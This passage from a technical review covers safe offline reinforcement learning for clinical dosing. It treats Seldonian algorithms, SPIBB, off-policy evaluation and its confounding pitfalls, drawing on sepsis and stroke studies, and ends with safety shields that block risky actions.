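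Thomas and colleagues later extended the idea to Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user describes the undesirable behaviour by a function g, which is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerated error probability δ. If the algorithm a turns a dataset D into a policy a(D), it must satisfy

$$P\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

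A Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data to find a candidate policy and a separate part to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no solution and the hospital keeps its current practice. In a 2019 study, researchers adjusted insulin doses for simulated people with diabetes under a constraint on low blood sugar. An ordinary algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, while the Seldonian algorithm rarely did.

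This framework can express the illustrative requirement exactly. The user sets g to the probability of serious failure minus 0.0001, and δ to 0.05. Whether the data can pass such a test is another matter. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use one of Thomas and colleagues' confidence limits, whose margin of error for n records is

$$\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} + \text{a term for the spread of the estimates}$$

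where b is the largest value that a single weighted record can take. In a task with one decision, where clinicians choose even the rarest action 10% of the time, b is 10 for a yes-or-no failure. If no record contains a failure, the second term is zero. The margin still falls to 0.0001 only after about 860,000 records. When an episode has many decisions, the weights multiply and b can grow exponentially with its length.

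Jagerman and colleagues developed an algorithm for search engines and similar systems, where each episode is a single decision. It automatically releases a new policy when that policy's lower confidence limit exceeds the upper limit of the policy in use. They prove that at any given time, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − 2δ of not releasing a worse policy, which is 90% at their setting of δ. In experiments with text classification and document retrieval, the algorithm performed at least as well as the starting policy and earned more reward during learning than the online and offline methods they compared it with.

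The algorithm checks after every interaction, so a 10% chance of error at each check could add up to a large chance over a year in a hospital. Using a small, fixed number of checks avoids this problem. The algorithm also evaluates the new policy on the records that trained it, but the confidence limit assumes the policy was chosen without looking at those records. A Seldonian algorithm avoids this second problem by testing the policy on separate data.

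### Keeping the baseline where records are few

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method from 2019, replaces ESRL's significance test with a count. If an action has fewer records in a state than a chosen threshold, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the clinicians did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

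Suppose a state occurs 100 times in the records, and the clinicians gave a low dose 60 times, a medium dose 37 times and a high dose 3 times. With a threshold of 10, three records are too few to judge the high dose, so the new policy still gives it 3% of the time and gives the better of the other two doses the remaining 97% of the time. If the three high doses were mistakes, the policy will reproduce them, whereas ESRL would not, because it falls back on the most common action.

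The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than a tolerance ζ below the clinicians'. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give a threshold that is large enough to ensure this:

$$N = \frac{32\,V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8S^2A^2}{\delta}$$

Here V is the largest possible return and γ is the discount factor. (The paper prints ζ without the square, which looks like a mistake because the units then don't match.) For a task as large as the sepsis study, with V = 1, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the threshold is about 8 million observations of each state-action pair, while the sepsis data have four. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the threshold rises to about 8 trillion.

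Engelen and colleagues point out that researchers therefore usually pick a convenient threshold and calculate the tolerance afterwards. Recent experiments used thresholds of 3 and 7. For a small benchmark with 26 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 7, the tightest formula Engelen and colleagues cite allows a loss of more than 70 times the largest possible return. SPIBB is a reasonable rule of thumb at such settings, but it provides no meaningful guarantee.

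Later work tries to get more out of the same records. Engelen and colleagues pool observations from different states when the user knows that those states share a probability, and discard actions that could not be best under any probabilities. On five small benchmarks, this reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Pooling suits an infusion pump that jams equally often whatever the patient's condition, but is less useful for patients' responses to a drug, because nobody knows in advance which states respond alike. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) similarly reduces the data needed in tasks where each variable depends on only a few others. It also proves a version of the guarantee for cases where the program has to estimate the behaviour policy from the records, which hospitals need because they have no formula for what their doctors do.

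SPIBB's guarantee also assumes that the baseline is safe. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that the guarantee does not limit how dangerous the resulting policy can be, and they add such a limit. Their program uses the records to compute a range for each transition probability, assumes the worst values within these ranges, and removes every action whose worst-case risk of reaching an unsafe state is too high. It removes such actions from the baseline too, so it would remove a clinician's occasional dangerous dose if there were enough records to reveal the danger, or if the dose's safety were too uncertain.

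They ran each method 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. With small datasets, the new version had higher average returns than plain SPIBB and generally did better in its worst 1% of runs. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts, even the new version's worst runs had higher returns than the unprotected methods had on average. With large datasets, the two versions performed about equally well.

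The risk limits in these experiments were 20% in three tasks and 1% in the maze, at 90% confidence, which is far above one in 10,000. Galesloot and colleagues also assume that the user knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. When no action met the limit, the program allowed those that came closest, and the guarantee does not cover these. With only four observations, their formula gives a single probability a margin of 0.68 on either side of the estimate at 95% confidence, so almost any action looks dangerous in the worst case.

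### Pessimistic estimates

A program that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated. Suppose a usual dose has an average reward of 0.80 over 400 records, and an unusual dose has 0.90 over 4. The second average could easily be luck, but the program would still choose the unusual dose. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer records. If the penalty is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of records, the usual dose scores 0.775 and the unusual one 0.65, so the program chooses the usual dose.

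Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, popularized this approach for neural networks. It lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states instead. At each update, its basic formula lowers a state's value by twice the penalty weight if training samples the state three times as often as it occurs in the data, and raises the value by half the weight if training samples the state half as often as it occurs.

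"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that, if the penalty weight is large enough, the estimated value is on average no higher than the true value. It also proves a guarantee of the same form as SPIBB's, that the new policy falls short of the behaviour policy by at most ζ with high probability. The weight needed depends on sampling errors that shrink with the square root of the number of records. If the unknown constant in this error term is set to 1, rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the term reaches 0.0001 only after 10 billion records of a state-action pair. For pairs with no records, the theory assumes a large but finite error.

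The analysis behind the penalty also assumes that values are stored in a table, whereas the working algorithm uses neural networks and adjusts the penalty weight during training, so the proofs do not cover the trained network. On standard simulated tasks for robot bodies and hands, Chen and colleagues obtained higher average returns than earlier CQL-type methods, which supports pessimism as a way to train a good policy from limited records. The worst-case ranges of Galesloot and colleagues apply the same pessimism to the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which is closer than average return to what a hospital has to know.

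### Bounding failures relative to a safe policy

Safe Policy Ratio (SPoRt), a method from 2025, limits the probability of failure per episode directly. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a base policy whose failure rate is already low. The base policy has to act with some randomness. They then train a faster or otherwise better policy under one restriction: in any state, it may choose an action at most κ times as often as the base policy does. (For continuous actions, the limit applies to probability densities.)

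Over T steps, any particular sequence of events is then at most κ<sup>T</sup> times as likely as under the base policy. The same holds for all the sequences that end in failure taken together, so

$$P(\text{failure under the new policy}) \le \kappa^T \times P(\text{failure under the base policy})$$

The bound requires no model of the task and holds before anyone has run the new policy, but only if the environment stays the same.

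The main test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.009 on its failure probability, at very high confidence. With κ = 1.12, the new policy reached the goal 2.1% sooner, but its bound is higher by a factor of κ<sup>T</sup>, about 11, which raises it to 0.1. At κ = 1.25, the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

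Long episodes make the restriction much tighter. Suppose a hospital's base dosing policy had completed 300,000 stays without a serious failure, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails in at most one stay in 100,000. The new policy could then be up to ten times as likely to fail and still meet the illustrative requirement. If it chooses a dose every minute for 50 hours, T is 3,000 and κ can be at most 1.0008. The new policy could not make any dose even 0.1% more likely, in relative terms, than the base policy does, which leaves almost no room for improvement. With one decision every four hours, T would be about 12 and κ could be 1.2. Less frequent decisions help for the same reason in the robot experiment, where Cloete and colleagues had the robot act at a tenth of the default rate.

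The robot performed much better in practice than the bound guaranteed. With the new policy trained under the restriction and κ raised to 100, it reached the goal 14.3% sooner, and 1,000 test runs still gave an upper limit of about 0.025 on its failure probability. A policy trained without regard to safety and then restricted at the same κ was faster still but failed far more often. The calculated bound can therefore justify a small first step away from a trusted policy, but a larger step needs evidence from runs of the new policy itself.

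## Estimating a policy's value from past records

A hospital wants some evidence about a new policy before using it on patients. Off-policy evaluation uses records of what clinicians did to estimate how well a different policy would have performed. Medical research depends heavily on this method. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies using records alone, two used a simulator, and only three tested them on people.

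### Reweighting the records

Suppose clinicians give a drug to a random 20% of patients with a certain condition, and a new policy would give it to 80%. Importance sampling corrects for this difference by counting each treated patient 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each untreated patient 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. If 18 of 20 treated patients and 56 of 80 untreated patients survived, the estimated survival under the new policy is

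$$\frac{18 \times 4 + 56 \times 0.25}{100} = 0.86$$

compared with 0.74 under the clinicians.

In longer episodes, the ratios for the separate steps multiply. Let π be the new policy, π<sub>b</sub> the behaviour policy and G<sub>i</sub> the return of recorded episode i. The weight of an episode and the estimate are

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i$$

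If G<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a stay with a serious failure and 0 otherwise, the result estimates the probability of a serious failure. Jiang and Li (2016) describe a step-wise version in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so later choices add no noise to earlier rewards.

An importance-sampling estimate is right on average if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take, the evaluator knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and the new policy was not trained on the same records. Hospitals have to estimate those probabilities, and the errors compound because the method multiplies probability ratios across time steps.

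A single estimate can still be far off. If 30 of the 100 patients had happened to receive the drug, with the same survival rates, the formula would give 1.2, an impossible survival rate of 120%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here it gives 0.87, but this version is biased. With only one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that the clinician obtained. As records accumulate, the estimate moves from the old policy's value towards the new policy's value (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016, *Bootstrapping with Models*). When only a few records carry weight, a dangerous policy can therefore look about as safe as the clinicians.

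### How quickly the records run out

Many learned policies are fixed, meaning that they always choose the same action in the same state. A single disagreement with the clinicians then gives the whole episode a weight of zero. If a fixed policy matches the recorded action with probability 0.7 at each step, the usable share of episodes is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028, \qquad 0.7^{120} \approx 3 \times 10^{-19}$$

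for 10 and 120 steps. So 2.8% of ten-step episodes remain usable, or about 370 of the 12,991 in Expert-Supervised RL's sepsis experiment. Practically no episodes of 120 steps remain in a dataset of any size. To keep half of them, the policy would have to agree with the clinicians 99.4% of the time at each step, which leaves it little room to improve on them.

The episodes that remain may also have very unequal weights. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses them as an equivalent number of equally weighted episodes:

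$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 100 patient episodes has a weight of 50 and the others have 0.5 each, the effective sample size (ESS) is about 4, because that one episode has about half of the total weight.

Real evaluations can be worse than this. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an ESS of 1.9 from 500 episodes for a sepsis policy based on a language model. One episode carried two-thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped the ratio at each step. The cap affected 47% of the ratios, so the estimate partly reflects the cap.

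Another common remedy is to soften a fixed policy. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) mix in 10% of the clinicians' estimated behaviour, which prevents weights of zero. In the ten-step example, softening raises the ESS from 2.8% of the records to about 5%. But the softened policy departs from the original at least once in about a quarter of stays, so the estimate is for a policy the hospital does not plan to use.

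Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, suggests a minimum effective sample size (ESS) of 10% of the records. That threshold rules out the least reliable estimates but is lenient for a safety claim. If 10,000 records have an ESS of 1,000 and contain no failures, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, roughly 30 times the illustrative requirement.

### Confidence bounds

In the ten-step example, about 30,000 usable stays without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 10<sup>-4</sup>. Only 2.8% of stays are usable, so this requires about 1.1 million recorded stays.

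General formulas require more, because they allow for any pattern of outcomes. Jiang and Li give the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality as

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where b is the range of a single weighted result and δ is the permitted chance of error. Each usable stay here has a weight of 1/0.028, or about 35. A margin of 0.0001 at 95% confidence then takes about 230 billion recorded stays. The bound that Jagerman and colleagues use takes account of how much the results actually vary, and would still need about 3 million stays without a failure.

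Because strict bounds are so wide, researchers usually use approximate ones, such as those from the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws n episodes at random from the n records, allowing repeats, calculates the estimate from them, and repeats this many times. The value that 5% of the results fall below becomes the lower bound at 95% confidence. Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe" because they have no guarantee for a finite dataset. They can be badly misleading for rare failures. If no usable record contains a failure, no resample does either, so the upper bound on the failure rate is zero.

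### Filling the gaps with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does not need any recorded episode to match the new policy throughout. It trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the return after action a in state s, assuming that the new policy chooses all later actions. Training minimises

$$\sum \left( Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\, \bar Q(s', \pi(s')) \right)^2$$

over the recorded steps, where r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and Q̄ a recent copy of Q. Repeated updates carry information about outcomes backwards from the end of each stay. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states.

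In effect, FQE can join the beginning of one patient's stay to the end of another's, provided clinicians took the relevant actions in similar states. If they never gave a certain dose, the network still estimates its value. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is generally hard to quantify from the data. More records may not remove this bias, because a model of the wrong form converges to an incorrect estimate.

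FQE is still much better than the value estimates produced during training, because training favours actions with overestimated values. In about 450 training runs on stroke records, Rhee found that the training estimates were 5 to 131 times the FQE results.

Doubly robust estimates combine a model with importance sampling. For a single decision, the estimate from one record is

$$\hat V_{DR} = \hat V(s) + \rho\left(r - \hat R(s,a)\right)$$

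where V̂(s) is the model's prediction for the new policy, R̂(s, a) its prediction for the recorded action and ρ the importance ratio. In the drug example, suppose a model predicts 95% survival with the drug and 70% without it, and therefore 90% under the new policy. Treated patients actually survived 90% of the time. They make up 20% of the records and have a weight of 4, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × (−0.05) = −0.04, which brings the estimate back to 86%.

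For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Proofs show that the doubly robust estimate, which combines a model with importance ratios, is right on average if the ratios are correct, and that a good model makes it less variable than importance sampling. When the evaluator has to estimate the ratios too, the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate if either the model or the ratios are accurate.

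Doubly robust estimation helps less with rare failures. Even a perfect model cannot predict which patient will have one, so a stay with a failure produces an error of nearly 1, multiplied by its full weight. If the new policy disagrees with the first recorded action, the ratio is zero and the estimate for that record is the model's prediction. When this happens for most records, FQE and a doubly robust estimate can agree just because both rely on the same model.

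### Why the patients differ

All these methods assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. When it does not, the estimates are confounded. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a program that could infer that any drug may cause death, because healthy people do not receive drugs.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) relates off-policy evaluation to the standard assumptions of causal inference. Every relevant treatment must have some chance of occurring in each kind of patient (positivity). The recorded outcome must be the one that would follow if the policy gave the same treatment (consistency). Treated and untreated patients must be comparable once the analysis accounts for recorded differences (exchangeability). Statisticians partly check exchangeability by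 reweighting the groups and testing whether they then have similar ages, blood pressures and other recorded traits. This check cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. The paper applies it to sepsis policies and notes that AI researchers seldom use it.

### The vasopressin study

Norepinephrine is the standard first drug for septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors can add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, an organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs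 get too little oxygen.

The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then validated it internally on 628 others and externally on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. In the external group, the rule advised vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians had given it to 31%. The rule also advised starting vasopressin earlier than clinicians did, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

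Weighted importance sampling estimated that the rule would score 31 points higher than the clinicians on the study's reward scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. In the internal validation data, the estimated difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

To study deaths, the researchers compared hours when the clinicians' action matched the rule with hours when it did not, using weights to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81) and kidney replacement therapy (0.47), but with no difference in the odds of mechanical ventilation (1.00). The association with death was weaker in several alternative analyses.

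| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main external analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| With hospital and intensive care unit characteristics, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

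A treatment effect should not depend on whether the analyst divides the day into one-hour or two-hour steps. These results show that the finding depends on choices another team could reasonably have made differently. They do not show that the original rule is useless, because each change also alters the learned rule.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested for confounding. They calculated an E-value, which is the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio R above 1, the formula is

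$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

A ratio below 1 has to be inverted first. Because death was common, the usual approximation to the risk ratio is the square root of the odds ratio. R is then 1/√0.81 = 1.11, which gives the reported E-value of 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so a hidden factor of that strength could remove the statistical significance.

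Early control of the infection's source could be such a factor. The data did not include the source or when doctors brought it under control. A team that drains an abscess promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, and the drainage could plausibly reduce the risk of death by a third.

The researchers ran two falsification tests, which look for associations where none should exist. In the first, they replaced death with death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, and found no significant association (1.17, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.44). But severity of illness does not affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered block, so this test would probably have given the same result even with serious confounding. A better test would use an outcome that depends on severity but not on vasopressin.

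The second test replaced the learned rule with starting vasopressin two hours after onset in every patient. It also found no association with death (1.10, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.30). Early vasopressin is an odd choice for a treatment that should have no effect, since most patients would also get it early under the learned rule. The result could mean that it matters which patients get vasopressin and when, or that the learned rule's apparent benefit has another cause.

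Three simple rules did worse than the clinicians' actual practice. One started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, another when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, and the third when blood pressure was still low at least 12 hours after onset. The learned rule therefore beat some obvious alternatives. But all three simple rules call for vasopressin only once a patient is very ill, so the patients whose treatment followed them may have been sicker in ways that the adjustment missed.

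The odds ratio of 0.81 is an association because doctors decided who received vasopressin and when. Randomisation would have balanced hidden differences between the groups on average. Here, as Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge, early vasopressin may have been a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself save lives. The doctors were also not following the rule. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin and who received it, only 338 received it in the hour the rule advised. The researchers call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

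### A gain that came from prognosis

Rhee studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six treatments in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on a scale from 0 to 6.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated the policy's advantage over the doctors at 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early worsening of symptoms, the estimated advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an approximate E-value of 18.37. These figures could easily have been presented as evidence of better treatment.

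Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and the model explained 70% of the variation. The new reward counted only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, and Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). With disability after one year as the outcome, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

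In principle, this adjustment should not change the difference between the two policies' values, because both policies treat the same patients and subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers both values by the same amount. The fall in the apparent gain therefore suggests that most of it came from errors in the fitted values that were linked to how ill patients were at the start. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. The E-value could not reveal this problem because it concerns hidden factors that affect treatment and outcome, whereas stroke severity was recorded and entered through the reward.

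The prediction model may also have absorbed some real benefit, a share Rhee cautiously estimates at 27%. But even the initial gain of 0.0101 was tiny, corresponding to only 6% of one point on the disability scale. The p-value of 0.0002 also overstates the certainty of the result, because it comes from 15 estimates based on overlapping parts of the same data. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in further strokes.

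An assessor of the vasopressin rule should ask for the same test, because lactate and organ failure at the start of shock also help predict the reward. The test matters more for the 31-point gain in reward than for the odds ratio, which comes from a mortality analysis that adjusts for severity.

### The AI Clinician and the length of a step

Much of this research follows the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They used intensive care records to learn doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, and estimated by weighted importance sampling that the learned policy would save more lives than the clinicians had. Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that the AI Clinician's four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. According to Rhee, later audits questioned whether such estimated gains reflect real benefits of treatment, and the 2018 paper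 did not report FQE as a second estimate. The AI Clinician's importance is now historical, because other studies copied its design. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 10 used only four-hour steps.

Long time steps can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse gives a vasopressor at 12:30 and blood pressure recovers by 15:00. If the software summarises everything between 12:00 and 16:00 as one state and one action, the state already includes the recovery. A policy trained on such data learns to respond to information it will not have when it makes the decision.

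The usual remedy is to take the measurements from the window before the action, as Sun and Tang do, but this can cause the opposite error. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises sharply at 13:00 and a nurse increases the insulin at 13:10. The processed record pairs the higher insulin dose with the normal blood sugar of the previous window, so the rise appears to follow the insulin. Among real intensive care patients on insulin, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of cases where a measurement and the response to it fell in the same window. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

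They measured the consequences with 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. A simulated clinician made decisions at irregular times, and three offline algorithms learned policies from the original records or from resampled versions. All policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. FQE on the data with two-hour or four-hour steps predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, which hid the problem. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records.

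In the simulator, the time between decisions was random and did not depend on the patient's condition. Real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the error may differ in a hospital. But the experiment shows that evaluators cannot detect a distortion by testing on data that contain the same distortion.

Shorter steps only partly solve the problem. In Sun and Tang's comparison of steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best in one training setup, but the pattern changed in another. Shorter steps also leave fewer usable records unless agreement per step rises. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. With 70% agreement per four-hour step, 0.08% of stays remain usable, and keeping the same share with one-hour steps requires 91% agreement per step. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural times of decisions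 and using methods that allow for irregular intervals.

Summarising records can also make a policy's value impossible to determine, as Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Imagine equal numbers of patients with rising and falling blood pressure, whose readings are recorded only as an average that is the same for everyone. Clinicians treat a random half of each group, while the new policy would treat only patients whose pressure is falling. Suppose those patients survive only if treated, and the others survive only if untreated. Everyone would then survive under the new policy. If the effects were reversed, everyone would die. In both cases the records show the same average pressure and 50% survival with or without treatment, so collecting more of them would not help.

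### Policies that copy end-of-life care

When doctors and families decide that further treatment is futile, staff reduce vasopressors and keep the patient comfortable. The records show falling doses in extremely ill patients, often with no reason given. A policy that imitates these records may learn to withdraw treatment from patients who could recover.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, compared two sepsis policies. The first imitated clinicians and received their earlier doses as input. The second received only the patient's condition and relied more on estimated values. The first policy matched the clinicians' doses more closely and had the higher FQE score, 65.3 against 63.4, each with a reported margin of about one point.

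Ren and Liao then changed only the lactate values in the test records. High lactate is a sign of severe shock, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. The imitator had the better standard scores, but its response to the change was more dangerous. As lactate rose to moderate and high levels, it reduced its overall treatment by about 15%, while the other policy increased treatment by about 10%.

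This audit used one training run of each policy, and changing lactate alone can create combinations of values that real patients rarely have. The explanation is also an inference, because the records did not label end-of-life care. A hospital with access to its own treatment orders could test the explanation by ending each episode before the switch to comfort care and retraining the policy.

### What an assessor should ask for

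The developer should first freeze the policy and set aside records that played no part in training it. An assessor can then ask for these results:

- **Data support.** The developer should report the effective sample size as a number of patients, for the policy that the hospital will actually use and separately for the sickest patients. A list of recommended actions with few or no precedents should go to clinicians for review.
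- **Agreement between estimators.** Weighted importance sampling, FQE and a doubly robust estimate should point the same way. The same methods should also recover the clinicians' known results when they evaluate a policy that imitates the clinicians.
- **Sensitivity to confounding.** The gain should survive different step lengths and a reward with the predicted outcome removed. The E-value should refer to the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect.
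- **A simple comparison.** The learned policy should beat a rule without any learning that treats about as many patients at about the same time. Otherwise the developer may have discovered only that earlier treatment is better, which a hospital could put into practice without a neural network.
- **External sites.** The results should hold at hospitals with different habits. In the vasopressin study, doctors in Pittsburgh typically started the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6, compared with 0.14 in California. Agreement between sites is weaker evidence if doctors at all of them reserve a drug for the same kind of patient, because they then share the same confounding.

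Rhee's six-step checklist covers much of this, but it comes from experience with one registry and nobody has validated it elsewhere.

A policy that passes these checks is ready for a prospective study under clinical supervision, but not to control the pump. Even ideal records on the scale of the vasopressin study could not show that a policy meets the illustrative requirement. If all 10,217 external patients had received the treatment the policy advised and none had suffered a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failure would still be about 3 in 10,000.

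## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

If a hospital cannot prove from its records that a policy is safe, it can rely less on the policy by adding a shield. The shield checks each action against a model of the task just before the system carries it out. Engineers can assess the shield without understanding the policy's neural network, but they have to assess the model of the task instead.

### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

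Engineers first write the safety rule in a formal language, usually linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A rule for the dosing policy might be that whenever one step doubles the dose, the next step does not raise it again. These shields can enforce only rules whose violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. For example, they can enforce "blood pressure returns to the normal range within 15 minutes" but not "the patient eventually recovers", because recovery could always come later.

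Software turns the rule into a small automaton that stores any past information the rule depends on, such as whether the last step doubled the dose. Once the system's state includes this information, the system obeys the rule as long as it avoids a given set of unsafe states.

The engineers then model the part of the task that affects safety. For a version of Pacman, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) left the coins out of the model because they do not affect whether the ghost catches the player. The model still had more than 100,000 states.

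From this model, a program computes the lowest achievable risk β(s) for each state s. This is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if every later action is the safest one available:

$$\beta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Suppose the safest action fails immediately with probability 0.001 and otherwise leads to a state with a risk of 0.002. The action's total risk is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002, or about 0.003.

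Value iteration solves the equation by starting with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applying the equation repeatedly. The values rise towards the correct ones, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk. A shield needs an upper bound on the risk, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also approaches the correct values from above and stops when the two bounds are close. The shield can then allow only actions that keep the risk within the limit.

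### Absolute and probabilistic shields

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield enforces absolute safety by blocking any action that could lead to a violation, however small the chance. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this shield only needs to check one step at a time. The system never reaches an unsafe state if it starts in a safe one, and the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. But if every dose carries some risk, no shield can achieve absolute safety.

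Probabilistic shields allow a small risk. The version that Jansen and colleagues published in 2020 compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. This rule does not limit the total risk over an episode. If the lowest risk is zero, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, as an absolute shield would.

### A risk budget over three steps

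Suppose an episode has three steps and the total risk of failure may be at most 0.01. At each step the policy chooses "fast", which fails with probability 0.004, or "slow", which fails with probability 0.001. Failure ends the episode. The total risks are

$$\text{two fast, one slow: } 1 - 0.996^2 \times 0.999 = 0.0090$$

$$\text{three fast: } 1 - 0.996^3 = 0.0120$$

Two fast steps are therefore allowed and three are not. A shield that looks only at the present state cannot enforce this. Before the last step, "fast" adds a risk of just 0.004, well under 0.01, whatever happened earlier. The shield has to keep a budget. If the budget is b and the chosen action fails with probability r, the budget after surviving the step is

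$$b' = \frac{b - r}{1 - r}$$

| Step | Budget before the step | Risk of "fast" now and "slow" afterwards | Is "fast" allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | no |

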